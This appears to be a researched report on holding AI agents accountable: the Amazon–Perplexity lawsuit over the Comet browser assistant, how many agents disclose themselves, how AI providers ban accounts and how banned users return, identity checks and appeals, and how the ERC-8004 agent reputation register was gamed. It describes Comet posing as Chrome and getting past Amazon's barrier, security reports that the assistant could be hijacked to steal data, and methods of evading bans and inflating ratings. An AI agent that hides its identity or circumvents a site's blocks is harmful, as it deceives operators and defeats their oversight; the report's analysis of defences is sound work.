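The dispute goes back to November 2024, when Perplexity was ordering goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it ran itself. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning things bought through someone else's account. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies agreed on terms. This is Amazon's version of events, from Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from its lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive.

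Comet, released in July 2025, works inside the customer's own browser and Amazon account. Amazon noticed it in early August. Amazon says Comet identified itself as Google Chrome in its user-agent string, the label a browser sends with each request. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon set up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a version that got past the barrier.

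Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. According to Amazon's lawsuit, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, he didn't deny that Comet was using Amazon's store without identifying itself. In its letter of 31 October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. It sued four days later, comparing Perplexity to an intruder who uses "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025).

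| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | A district judge in California grants a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that bars Comet's assistant from shopping on Amazon |
| During the appeal | The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspends the order |
| 4 August | The Ninth Circuit cancels the order and returns the case to the district court |
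| 18 August | Amazon asks the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit refuses |

The district judge, Maxine Chesney, had called the question close. Amazon called Comet "uniquely reckless" in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The appeals court refused the request, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

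Amazon has since amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon has also blocked Muse, a Meta AI product, from its store.

### Which computer contacts Amazon

The August ruling depended on how Comet works. The court found the clearest explanation in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group, Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser) and others filed in support of Perplexity.

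Suppose a Comet user asks the assistant to find a chemistry textbook on Amazon.

1. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request.
3. An AI system on those servers chooses the next step, such as opening a particular listing, and sends back an instruction.
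4. The assistant carries out the instruction, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon therefore receives requests only from the user's computer. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, according to the brief. The court found this consistent with how both companies described the system (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

The two sides also disagree about passwords. Kaba points out that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect them. EFF says passwords stay on the user's device and only the browser handles them. Both could be right, since Perplexity's terms may permit collection that its software doesn't carry out.

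Perplexity compared the assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. That comparison seems to understate the assistant's role, because the user chooses only the goal, while Perplexity's servers choose most of the clicks. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

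### Why the court held that the user does the accessing

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is primarily a criminal statute, but companies can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without permission or beyond what it was permitted to do, obtained information that way, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The court stopped at the first requirement because it concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

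The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It held that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The person accessing Amazon's system therefore had to be either the user or Perplexity. The Supreme Court had already defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's system by receiving screenshots from the user's computer and sending back instructions, so the user was the one who accessed it.

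Earlier cases offered only partial guidance. The Ninth Circuit had held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the judges had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. Another case involved a BrandTotal browser extension that only collected data Facebook had already sent to the user, whereas Comet's assistant also acts on the page.

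The court also worried that if using an unwelcome agent counted as hacking, an ordinary shopper might be committing a crime. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the judges applied that rule here even though Amazon's case was civil.

Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly and covers a person who causes unauthorised access, but the court again decided that this person was the user. This finding looks more open to challenge, because each instruction from Perplexity's servers leads the browser to request something from Amazon. Perplexity therefore arguably causes the access even if it never enters Amazon's system.

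The judges also doubted that Amazon would suffer serious harm without the injunction. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. The court treated this as a complaint about a worse shopping experience, not proof that Amazon was losing customers' goodwill, according to Rijo's *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (2026). The court called the cybersecurity argument "weak" because Amazon had offered little evidence for it. Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether the judges would have thought differently after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which happened a month after the hearing.

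### What the court left open

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its computer-crime claims on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court didn't decide whether Perplexity had permission to use the shop or whether Amazon had suffered the loss those claims require. Both sides can still bring new evidence to the district court. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers contacted its own, the ruling would lose its main factual basis.

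A court might also rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers, because it is harder to argue that only the user is accessing Amazon's pages when the developer's own computers open them. In this case, the court expressly left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be accessing a website. It also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, for what the assistant does.

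In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn used such terms successfully against the data company hiQ. The company won a computer-crime ruling against LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but a district court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

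Amazon's terms may be less useful against Perplexity. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to Amazon users who deploy an agent or let someone else deploy one, not to outside companies. The customer may therefore be the one breaking the contract. Perplexity ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024, which might give Amazon a contract claim over that episode, but Comet uses the customer's account.

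Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, compares the case with Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and helped them avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. Goldman asks whether the new ruling would let Ticketmaster sue only the brokers, or whether Amazon might also beat Perplexity under another legal theory. The Ninth Circuit has not said how much help makes a software supplier the legally responsible party.

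### Should an agent have to declare itself?

Amazon argues that it can't protect customers from an agent it can't recognise. Kaba cites security reports that a single click could make Comet's assistant steal data, and that the assistant would visit an obvious phishing site and then ask its user for bank login details. If a hijacked assistant looks like an ordinary Chrome user, Amazon can't watch it more closely or contact its developer when something goes wrong. Amazon also had to pay staff to trace Comet's activity, and again after Perplexity got past the barrier.

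Amazon says in its public statement that other businesses already work openly with the companies they buy from. For example, food delivery apps identify themselves to restaurants, and online travel agencies identify themselves to airlines. Amazon believes a service should be able to decide whether to take part.

Perplexity objects mainly to letting Amazon decide whether to block Comet. It told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). A label that identified Comet would also have let Amazon block it.

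Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which covers only products sold on Amazon. An outside agent could compare prices across several shops and send the customer elsewhere. EFF argues that Amazon can make such an agent much less useful by shutting it out, because its comparisons would then omit the world's largest seller. As a precedent, EFF cites research on airlines that used legal threats against fare-comparison services. The research put the cost to consumers at $7.3 billion a year, with fares sometimes rising by more than 20%.

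The airline example supports a limit on exclusion more than a right for agents to go unidentified. Without such a limit, an agent that competes with the shop has good reason to stay hidden. If a dominant shop had to accept every agent that behaved properly, an honest agent would lose much less by identifying itself. But somebody would have to decide what counts as proper behaviour, and the shop would have a commercial reason to define it narrowly.

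Having to identify their software can be a problem for journalists and researchers even if no website excludes them. ProPublica used software that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. If the software had announced itself, Amazon could have shown it different results. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that holding Perplexity liable would expose people who do such work to civil and criminal penalties.

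The Ninth Circuit said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", in a passage quoted by MediaPost. But the court didn't hold that agents have a right to conceal what they are.

### How many agents declare themselves

Comet is not unusual in this respect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 and found that most don't disclose by default that they are AI, either to users or to third parties.

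| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure to users or third parties that they are AI agents | 21 |
| Stable user-agent strings and network address ranges that websites can check | 7 |

Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* reports these counts. It also reports that a group of agents nearly as large as the seven uses labels like Chrome's and connects from home or local network addresses. BrowserUse, a free agent program, is advertised as getting past anti-bot systems and browsing "like a human".

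The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists no published user-agent string for Perplexity's browser. The browser's requests appear to come from the user's home internet connection, and the entry relies on outside reports that its user-agent string matches Chrome's. This agrees with Amazon's account.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments. Some agents may therefore identify themselves in ways that their developers never documented. The Index counts products, not visits, so it doesn't support Gizmodo's conclusion that websites mistake most agent activity for human traffic. One very popular agent that signs its requests could make more visits than several obscure ones that don't. Thirteen of the 30 agents automate work inside businesses, so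 disclosure to outside websites may matter less for them.

### Excluding an agent after repeated abuse

After the ruling, Amazon can still refuse to serve Comet, and any website can refuse an agent it recognises. But at least for now, Amazon cannot use computer-crime law against a developer that helps its agent get past the refusal.

Suppose a marketplace wants to shut out the shopping assistant that frightens sellers with false counterfeit reports, after receiving dozens of complaints about it.

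| Option | Whom it affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests that carry the agent's label or signature | Everyone who uses that agent | The agent has to declare itself |
| Detect the agent by its behaviour and block it | Everyone who uses it, and perhaps some people who don't | The developer can change the behaviour, as Perplexity did within 24 hours |
| Suspend the buyer's account under the terms of service | One buyer | Other buyers' copies continue |
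| Sue the developer under computer-crime law | The developer | Likely to fail in the Ninth Circuit if the agent works as Comet does |
| Sue the developer for breach of contract or in tort | The developer | The developer may not have agreed to the terms, and the court left tort claims undecided |

Suspending the account makes sense if one buyer told the assistant to lie. But if the lie comes from the software firm's standing instructions, every customer's copy may send the same false message, and the marketplace would be punishing buyers one by one for a fault in the product. Many of them might not know about the messages. To stop the product as a whole, the marketplace has to be able to recognise it.

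A marketplace with dozens of frightened sellers would have better evidence of harm than Amazon did. But it would have to show that the complaints were about the same product, which is difficult if every copy of the agent appears to be a different person using Chrome. Payment records wouldn't necessarily help, since each buyer might pay with their own card. The marketplace might have to ask buyers what software they used, or compare the wording of the messages.

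The ruling may also make such agents more common. Ropes & Gray advises AI developers that they run less risk under the hacking law if the user's device remains the point of contact with other companies' systems. Loosemore warned that a website may be unable to tell agents that work this way from its customers. A developer that moves its agent from its own servers to the customer's browser could therefore reduce its legal risk and make the agent harder to exclude.

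## Banning accounts that misuse AI, and the problem of users who return

A website that can't tell an agent from an ordinary Chrome user has little chance of shutting it out. The company that runs the agent's model is better placed to do so, because the agent has to call the model through an account that the company can close. The exception is when the operator runs a downloadable model at home. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

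These figures count accounts, not people. Someone who opens a thousand throwaway accounts adds a thousand bans, so part of the increase may come from the same users returning. Many of the cases providers have published involve people using a chatbot themselves, with no agent acting alone. The provider penalizes the account in either case.

### From a warning to a ban

Providers look for misuse with automated detection and also take reports from users. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both.

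The mildest penalties affect a single request. OpenAI tells customers of Daybreak, its programme for security researchers, that its systems may block a risky request, slow it down or send it to a different model. Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules. For customers who connect their own software to its models, it bases warnings on the amount of misuse across the whole account. If the shopping assistant that frightened sellers ran on such an account, the software firm would get the warning and have to work out which customer's copy had caused it.

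A provider can then suspend the account or close it permanently. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, and members in good standing may ask for a review. Its reasons for banning people include repeated violations and opening an account in a country it doesn't serve.

### Banned operations that came back

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. The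 Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) gives the same counts of journalists and articles, but both reports rely on OpenAI.

The first of the articles appeared in July 2025, so the campaign had been publishing for about fifteen months. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators connected through VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from another country. The Iranian operators did the same. OpenAI did not identify the people or organisations behind the Iranian campaign, so it will have to recognise them by something other than their names if they open new accounts.

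Banned users may well try to return. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to STORM-2035, an Iran-linked operation. Six months later it banned five accounts that were writing for that operation and another Iranian one, according to OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025). By June 2025 it had banned more accounts, whose behavior OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes as "recidivist activity".

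A Russian operation called Stop News, which OpenAI exposed in October 2024, also came back within a year. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) explains that the new accounts wrote for the same websites, which posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI could therefore recognise the operators by where their work appeared.

The bans may have had some effect on Stop News. VIGINUM, a French government agency that OpenAI quotes, found that the operation used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. But the operators had also started asking ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator. Their main account on X had only 172 followers, so the bans may not have protected many readers. These cases include only the returning users whom OpenAI caught.

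### One customer behind thousands of accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its Claude models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
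|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

The three figures add up to 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 per account. None of the companies had responded when TechInformed covered the accusation. Anthropic's evidence is mainly its own records, which outsiders can't check, although it says other companies in some cases saw the same users on their platforms. OpenAI separately told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

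Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. These services run large numbers of fraudulent accounts, spread the traffic among them, and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. Banning one account does little harm to the reseller and almost none to the company behind the requests.

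To find such a campaign, a provider has to notice that many accounts are connected. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts are not. A provider can link the accounts without knowing anybody's name, though Anthropic says the records also led it to particular DeepSeek researchers.

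### What a second flag adds

Linking events to one identity also helps a provider avoid banning honest users, because when abuse is rare, most of the alerts from even a good detector are false.

Suppose a provider hosts a million agents and 1,000 of them are abusive. Its detector flags 99% of the abusive agents and 1% of the honest ones, which comes to 990 abusive agents and 9,990 honest ones. If the provider banned every flagged agent, it would ban about ten honest agents for each abusive one.

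Now suppose the provider checks each agent twice and bans only those it flags both times. If the errors are independent, it flags about 980 abusive agents twice (1,000 × 0.99 × 0.99) and about 100 honest ones (999,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). About 91% of the agents with two flags are therefore abusive. The provider can achieve this with the same detector, as long as it knows that both flags concern the same agent.

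As with repeated log searches, the errors may not be independent. The table shows what happens as wrongly flagged agents become more likely to be wrongly flagged again.

| Chance of a second wrong flag after the first | Honest agents with two flags | Share of twice-flagged agents that are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 91% |
| 10% | 999 | 50% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 16% |
| 100% | 9,990 | 9% |

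In the last row, the second flag adds nothing. A provider would do better to check the first flag against a different kind of evidence, such as a victim's complaint or a human review of the session.

People can lie in their complaints. If rivals file two false complaints against each of 1,000 honest agents, and the provider counts these as flags, the 91% falls to about 47%. Software could file those 2,000 complaints with very little work. A provider therefore also needs to know whether its complaints come from separate people.

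The two-flag rule fails if abusive users can freely change their names. An abuser who opens a new account after each flag never gets a second flag on the same account. Honest users keep their accounts, so their flags add up. The provider would then ban the 100 unlucky honest agents and none of the abusive ones.

### When losing an account is a deterrent

A simple condition describes when the threat of a ban should put off someone who is only after money. Let *g* be the gain from the abuse and *p* the chance that the provider catches the user. A user who loses the account has to pay *c* for a new identity and also loses *V*, the value of the old account's standing, such as its higher limits or access to special models. On average the user then loses *p*(*c* + *V*), so the ban deters only if

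*p*(*c* + *V*) > *g*.

This assumes that the user keeps the gain even when the provider catches them, and that nobody prosecutes or sues them.

Suppose the gain is $50. The costs below are invented.

| | Cheap account | Verified account | Stolen verified account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new identity (*c*) | $2 | $300 | $40 |
| Value of lost standing (*V*) | $0 | $1,000 | $0 to the thief |
| Total loss after a ban | $2 | $1,300 | $40 |
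| Detection rate needed to deter | Impossible | Over 4% | Impossible |

With the cheap account, abuse stays profitable even if the provider catches every abuser, because a ban takes away only $2 from someone who has made $50. With the verified account, the provider needs to catch only about one abuser in 25 to make abuse unprofitable.

Verification deters misuse less when an account is stolen, because the account's standing belongs to its rightful owner. If the platform bans the account, the thief loses only the price paid for it, while the owner may lose access worth $1,000. Resellers also weaken the deterrent, since they can treat bans as a business expense and raise their prices to cover it.

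The condition also fails when the gain is large. If the abuse is worth $2,000, even guaranteed detection wouldn't deter the verified user. A government that pays for propaganda may not care about the price of accounts. A ban can still interrupt such an operation, as it may have done with Stop News, but the operators will have reason to come back.

### How cheap names hurt honest newcomers

One way to discourage people from taking new identities is to treat every newcomer badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this with a mathematical model in which many players meet in random pairs. Each pair does best if both cooperate, but either player can gain by cheating the other. Everyone can see the record attached to a player's name, but anyone can take a new name and start again.

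If players trusted newcomers until they misbehaved, a cheat could return under a new name after every fraud and find new victims. Cooperation survives if established players treat newcomers poorly for a while, which the paper calls making them "pay their dues". A cheat who changes names is then treated poorly again, but unfortunately every honest newcomer is treated poorly too.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation, as long as people can change names freely and there is a small chance of mistakes. Without mistakes, a community could be much harsher towards anyone with any bad mark on their record. Their result explains why a provider that lets anybody open an account in a minute may have to give all new accounts low limits and little trust.

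They considered two remedies. The first was an entry fee, which would make replacing a name cost money, so newcomers would deserve trust from the start. But a fee also keeps out honest people who would gain little from joining. A $60 fee would deter the $50 abuse in the example if detection were nearly certain, but it would also deter a student who wanted to use an agent twice.

The other remedy is a free name that nobody can replace. An intermediary checks that each person gets only one name for a given community, and uses encryption so that even the intermediary can't tell which name a person received. A banned user could then stay anonymous but couldn't return under a new name. Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise argued that disposable identities cause the trouble, not anonymity. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where each person who attended would receive one online identity. Holding the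 parties at the same time would stop anyone from attending two, but organising them for the users of a global AI service would be difficult.

### Who has to show identification

AI companies have mostly chosen the simpler method of asking for government identification when a use is sensitive or an account looks suspicious.

OpenAI began verifying organisations in 2025 after a small number of developers had broken its terms, according to heise online's *AI access only with verification*. *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* reports that developers must show a government ID to use the most advanced models through OpenAI's API, and that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. By itself, that limit would slow a banned developer but not stop them, since one passport could verify about four organisations a year. It would work better if OpenAI also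 compared each ID with those of banned developers.

The strictest checks are for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers can make the same request. Anthropic's public models block most of this work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access with fewer blocks for security professionals who qualify. OpenAI's equivalent for individuals requires a government ID check and other signals, such as the condition of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since the autumn it has also required a hardware key, a small physical device that stores the login secret so that nobody can copy it.

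The ID check connects a person to the account, which gives that person something to lose. The hardware key makes it harder for anyone else to use the account. In the deterrence example, the key would raise the $40 price of a stolen account, perhaps enough to make the theft pointless.

Ordinary users may also have to identify themselves. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a live selfie, when someone uses certain capabilities or as part of a routine check. In June 2026 a spokesperson said a change to the company's privacy policy concerned a small number of flagged accounts, whose owners could show ID as part of an appeal instead of being suspended outright (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026).

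The identity company Persona holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic, which can view them when it reviews an appeal. Any such collection is attractive to thieves. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) makes this point about laws that require websites to check users' ages, and it applies here too. A stolen passport scan could help someone pass another company's identity check, which would make false identities easier to get.

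### Thieves with a good customer's account

A verified account is worth stealing because its owner has already passed the checks. When OpenAI introduced checks on organisations, the analyst Litan told IT Brew (2025) that verification was "just not enough" because criminals could break into a machine that was already logged in. Litan recommended watching each account for unusual behaviour.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), some recent misuse involved login details stolen from business customers, and the thefts were hard to detect without monitoring the customers' traffic. Many businesses, however, want Anthropic to agree to keep none of their data. Anthropic planned to start introducing a system in the autumn that stores the records needed to detect misuse in cloud storage the customer controls.

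OpenAI's contract gives customers of its cybersecurity programme a further reason to guard their accounts. If someone uses a customer's approved login in breach of the terms and a third party has to be compensated, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, unless the customer is a government body that can't legally agree to this. The wording seems broad enough to include use by a thief, though the clause does nothing to deter the thief.

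### Does a ban follow a user to another company?

Bans don't seem to carry over automatically from one AI company to another, but companies do share evidence. After the copying campaigns, Anthropic gave other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities technical indicators, which are clues that help others recognise the same activity. In 2024, after OpenAI shared information about STORM-2035, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024).

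Published reports can also help connect a banned user's activity across companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes A2Z, an operation that OpenAI had banned and that later turned up at Anthropic. The two companies' public reports revealed the connection. Such reports help explain an operation, but they may come out months after the user has moved to another service.

Users can also use models from several companies from the start, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work, in which case a ban by one company removes only one of their several tools.

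A shared list of banned people would close this gap, but somebody whom one provider banned wrongly would lose access to all of them, possibly without knowing which company to ask for a correction. Sharing clues is safer because each company still has to look at its own evidence before it bans anyone.

### Appeals, and penalties that end

Anthropic's figures on appeals give some idea of how often bans are wrong. The number of bans for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, which campaigns for better appeals and repeats Anthropic's data.

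| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in the latest period, which may mean that Anthropic's detection had started to catch more honest users. It doesn't mean that a tenth of all bans were wrong, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Somebody with thousands of fake accounts probably wouldn't appeal every ban, but some honest users will also have given up without appealing.

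Appeals become more important as identity checks get stronger. Someone who wrongly loses a throwaway account can quickly open another, even if the rules forbid it, but a ban tied to their passport prevents this and may cut them off from a tool they need for work. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed identity check for Daybreak or explain the reasons for it. OpenAI also apologised after a fault in its verification process led it to remove some customers' access, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

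No AI Lockout calls for each appeal to receive a real review, a reason and a way to regain access. Reasons are the hardest of these to provide, because an abuser can use a precise explanation to avoid detection next time. But a provider could at least tell an honest user which rule they allegedly broke and in which week, so that they can respond.

Penalties could also expire. Suppose an honest agent has a 1% chance each month of being wrongly flagged, and a provider bans any agent that ever gets two flags. After five years, the provider will have banned about 12% of its honest agents. If each flag expires after a year, the figure falls to about 5%. Old flags are poor evidence about an agent whose model or instructions have since changed. Anthropic's help pages explain how to appeal a ban but list no end date for bans.

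A ban that expires is a weaker deterrent, though it may still be enough for small offences. In the earlier example, suppose a one-year ban costs the verified user $300 of standing, while a permanent one costs $1,000. To deter a $50 fraud, the provider would then have to catch about 8% of abusers, up from 4%. Someone who breaks into hospital computers may gain thousands of dollars and do much greater harm, and a provider has little reason to readmit that person after a year.

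## An open register of agent reputations, and how it was gamed

A user banned by one AI company can often go to another. ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, would give every agent a public record that any service could read. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, so no single company can quietly change an entry. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate it. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard, according to a blockchain company's guide (Singh, 2026). ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and reached two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a few days later.

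### How an agent gets a record

| Register | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner's account, and a link to a file that describes the agent and its services |
| Reputation | Each rating, the reviewer's account, and up to two labels for what the rating measures |
| Validation | The results of independent checks on the agent's work (still unused in May 2026) |

Suppose the software firm from the earlier examples registers its shopping assistant. The assistant gets the next free number, as a token that the firm can later sell or give away. A customer who has used the assistant can rate it from their own account, for example with a score of 87 and the label "quality". They can attach a file with more detail, including proof of payment. Anyone can post a reply to the rating. If the customer later withdraws it, the register keeps it but marks it as withdrawn.

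The program that runs the reputation register rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner and operators. It accepts ratings from every other account without requiring evidence that the reviewer has used the agent.

Earlier drafts had stricter rules for ratings. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) required an agent to authorise each client to rate it when it accepted that client's task. A later version from Ethereum kept this permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but Ethereum conceded that fake clients could still inflate a rating. A dishonest agent would authorise them. The program now in use has neither the permission nor the limit. One advantage of dropping the permission is that an agent can no longer withhold it from a client who seems likely to complain.

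Anyone who asks the register for a summary has to list the reviewers whose ratings should count, as CryptoSlate explains. People were never meant to trust a plain average of all the ratings, and the standard leaves it to outside services to work out which reviewers are credible.

### What the registers contained

In June 2026, Xiong, Li and colleagues published *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the first study of the standard across several blockchains. They collected every entry in the identity and reputation registers on Ethereum, BSC and Base up to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and recorded the fees and related payments. Their data cover 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings.

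| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
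| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row counts services that owners declared, whether or not they worked, although the paper's abstract calls them "live". More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no linked file. Nearly half came from 446 transactions, each of which registered several agents. The same stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BSC.

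The number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are in use. It is legitimate to reserve a number before an agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in bulk and then pass them to their users. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate count by OB-David, found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no ratings by 9 June, and that agents rarely rated each other.

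The ratings also lack a common scale. Reviewers can use the same field for quality, response time or revenue in dollars, and 730 ratings on Base recorded revenue. An agent with a quality score of 80 and a revenue entry of 1,600 would have a meaningless average of 840. Averaging only ratings with the same label doesn't solve this, because some reviewers who used the label "review" scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

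### One rating against 1,552

Suppose the shopping assistant has 20 ratings, all of them 90, and a competitor wants to bring its average down to 10. If *n* ratings have an average of *m*, the single extra rating that moves the average to a target *t* is

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

In this example, the rating needed is 21 × 10 − 20 × 90 = −1,590. The register accepts it, because the only limit on a rating's size is a number with 38 zeros. A long record of honest ratings gives little protection. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

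Attackers don't seem to have made much use of this weakness in the arithmetic. The study found only 20 negative ratings on Base, and nearly all the ratings above 100 were revenue figures.

One fix is to limit ratings to between 0 and 100. Another is to use the median, the middle rating when all are in order, which a single extreme value can hardly move. The table shows what the competitor would have to pay, at the study's median fees, to lower the assistant's score from 90 to 10 or less.

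| Scoring rule | Fake ratings needed | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, any value allowed | 1 | $0.003 | $0.06 |
| Plain average, 0 to 100 only | 160 | $0.43 | $8.80 |
| Median, 0 to 100 only | 21 | $0.06 | $1.16 |

Both repairs stop the single-rating attack, but neither makes attacks difficult. The median takes fewer fake ratings to defeat here, because it fails as soon as they outnumber the honest ones. Raising a score can take even fewer. With ratings limited to 0 to 100, the median agent in the study needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

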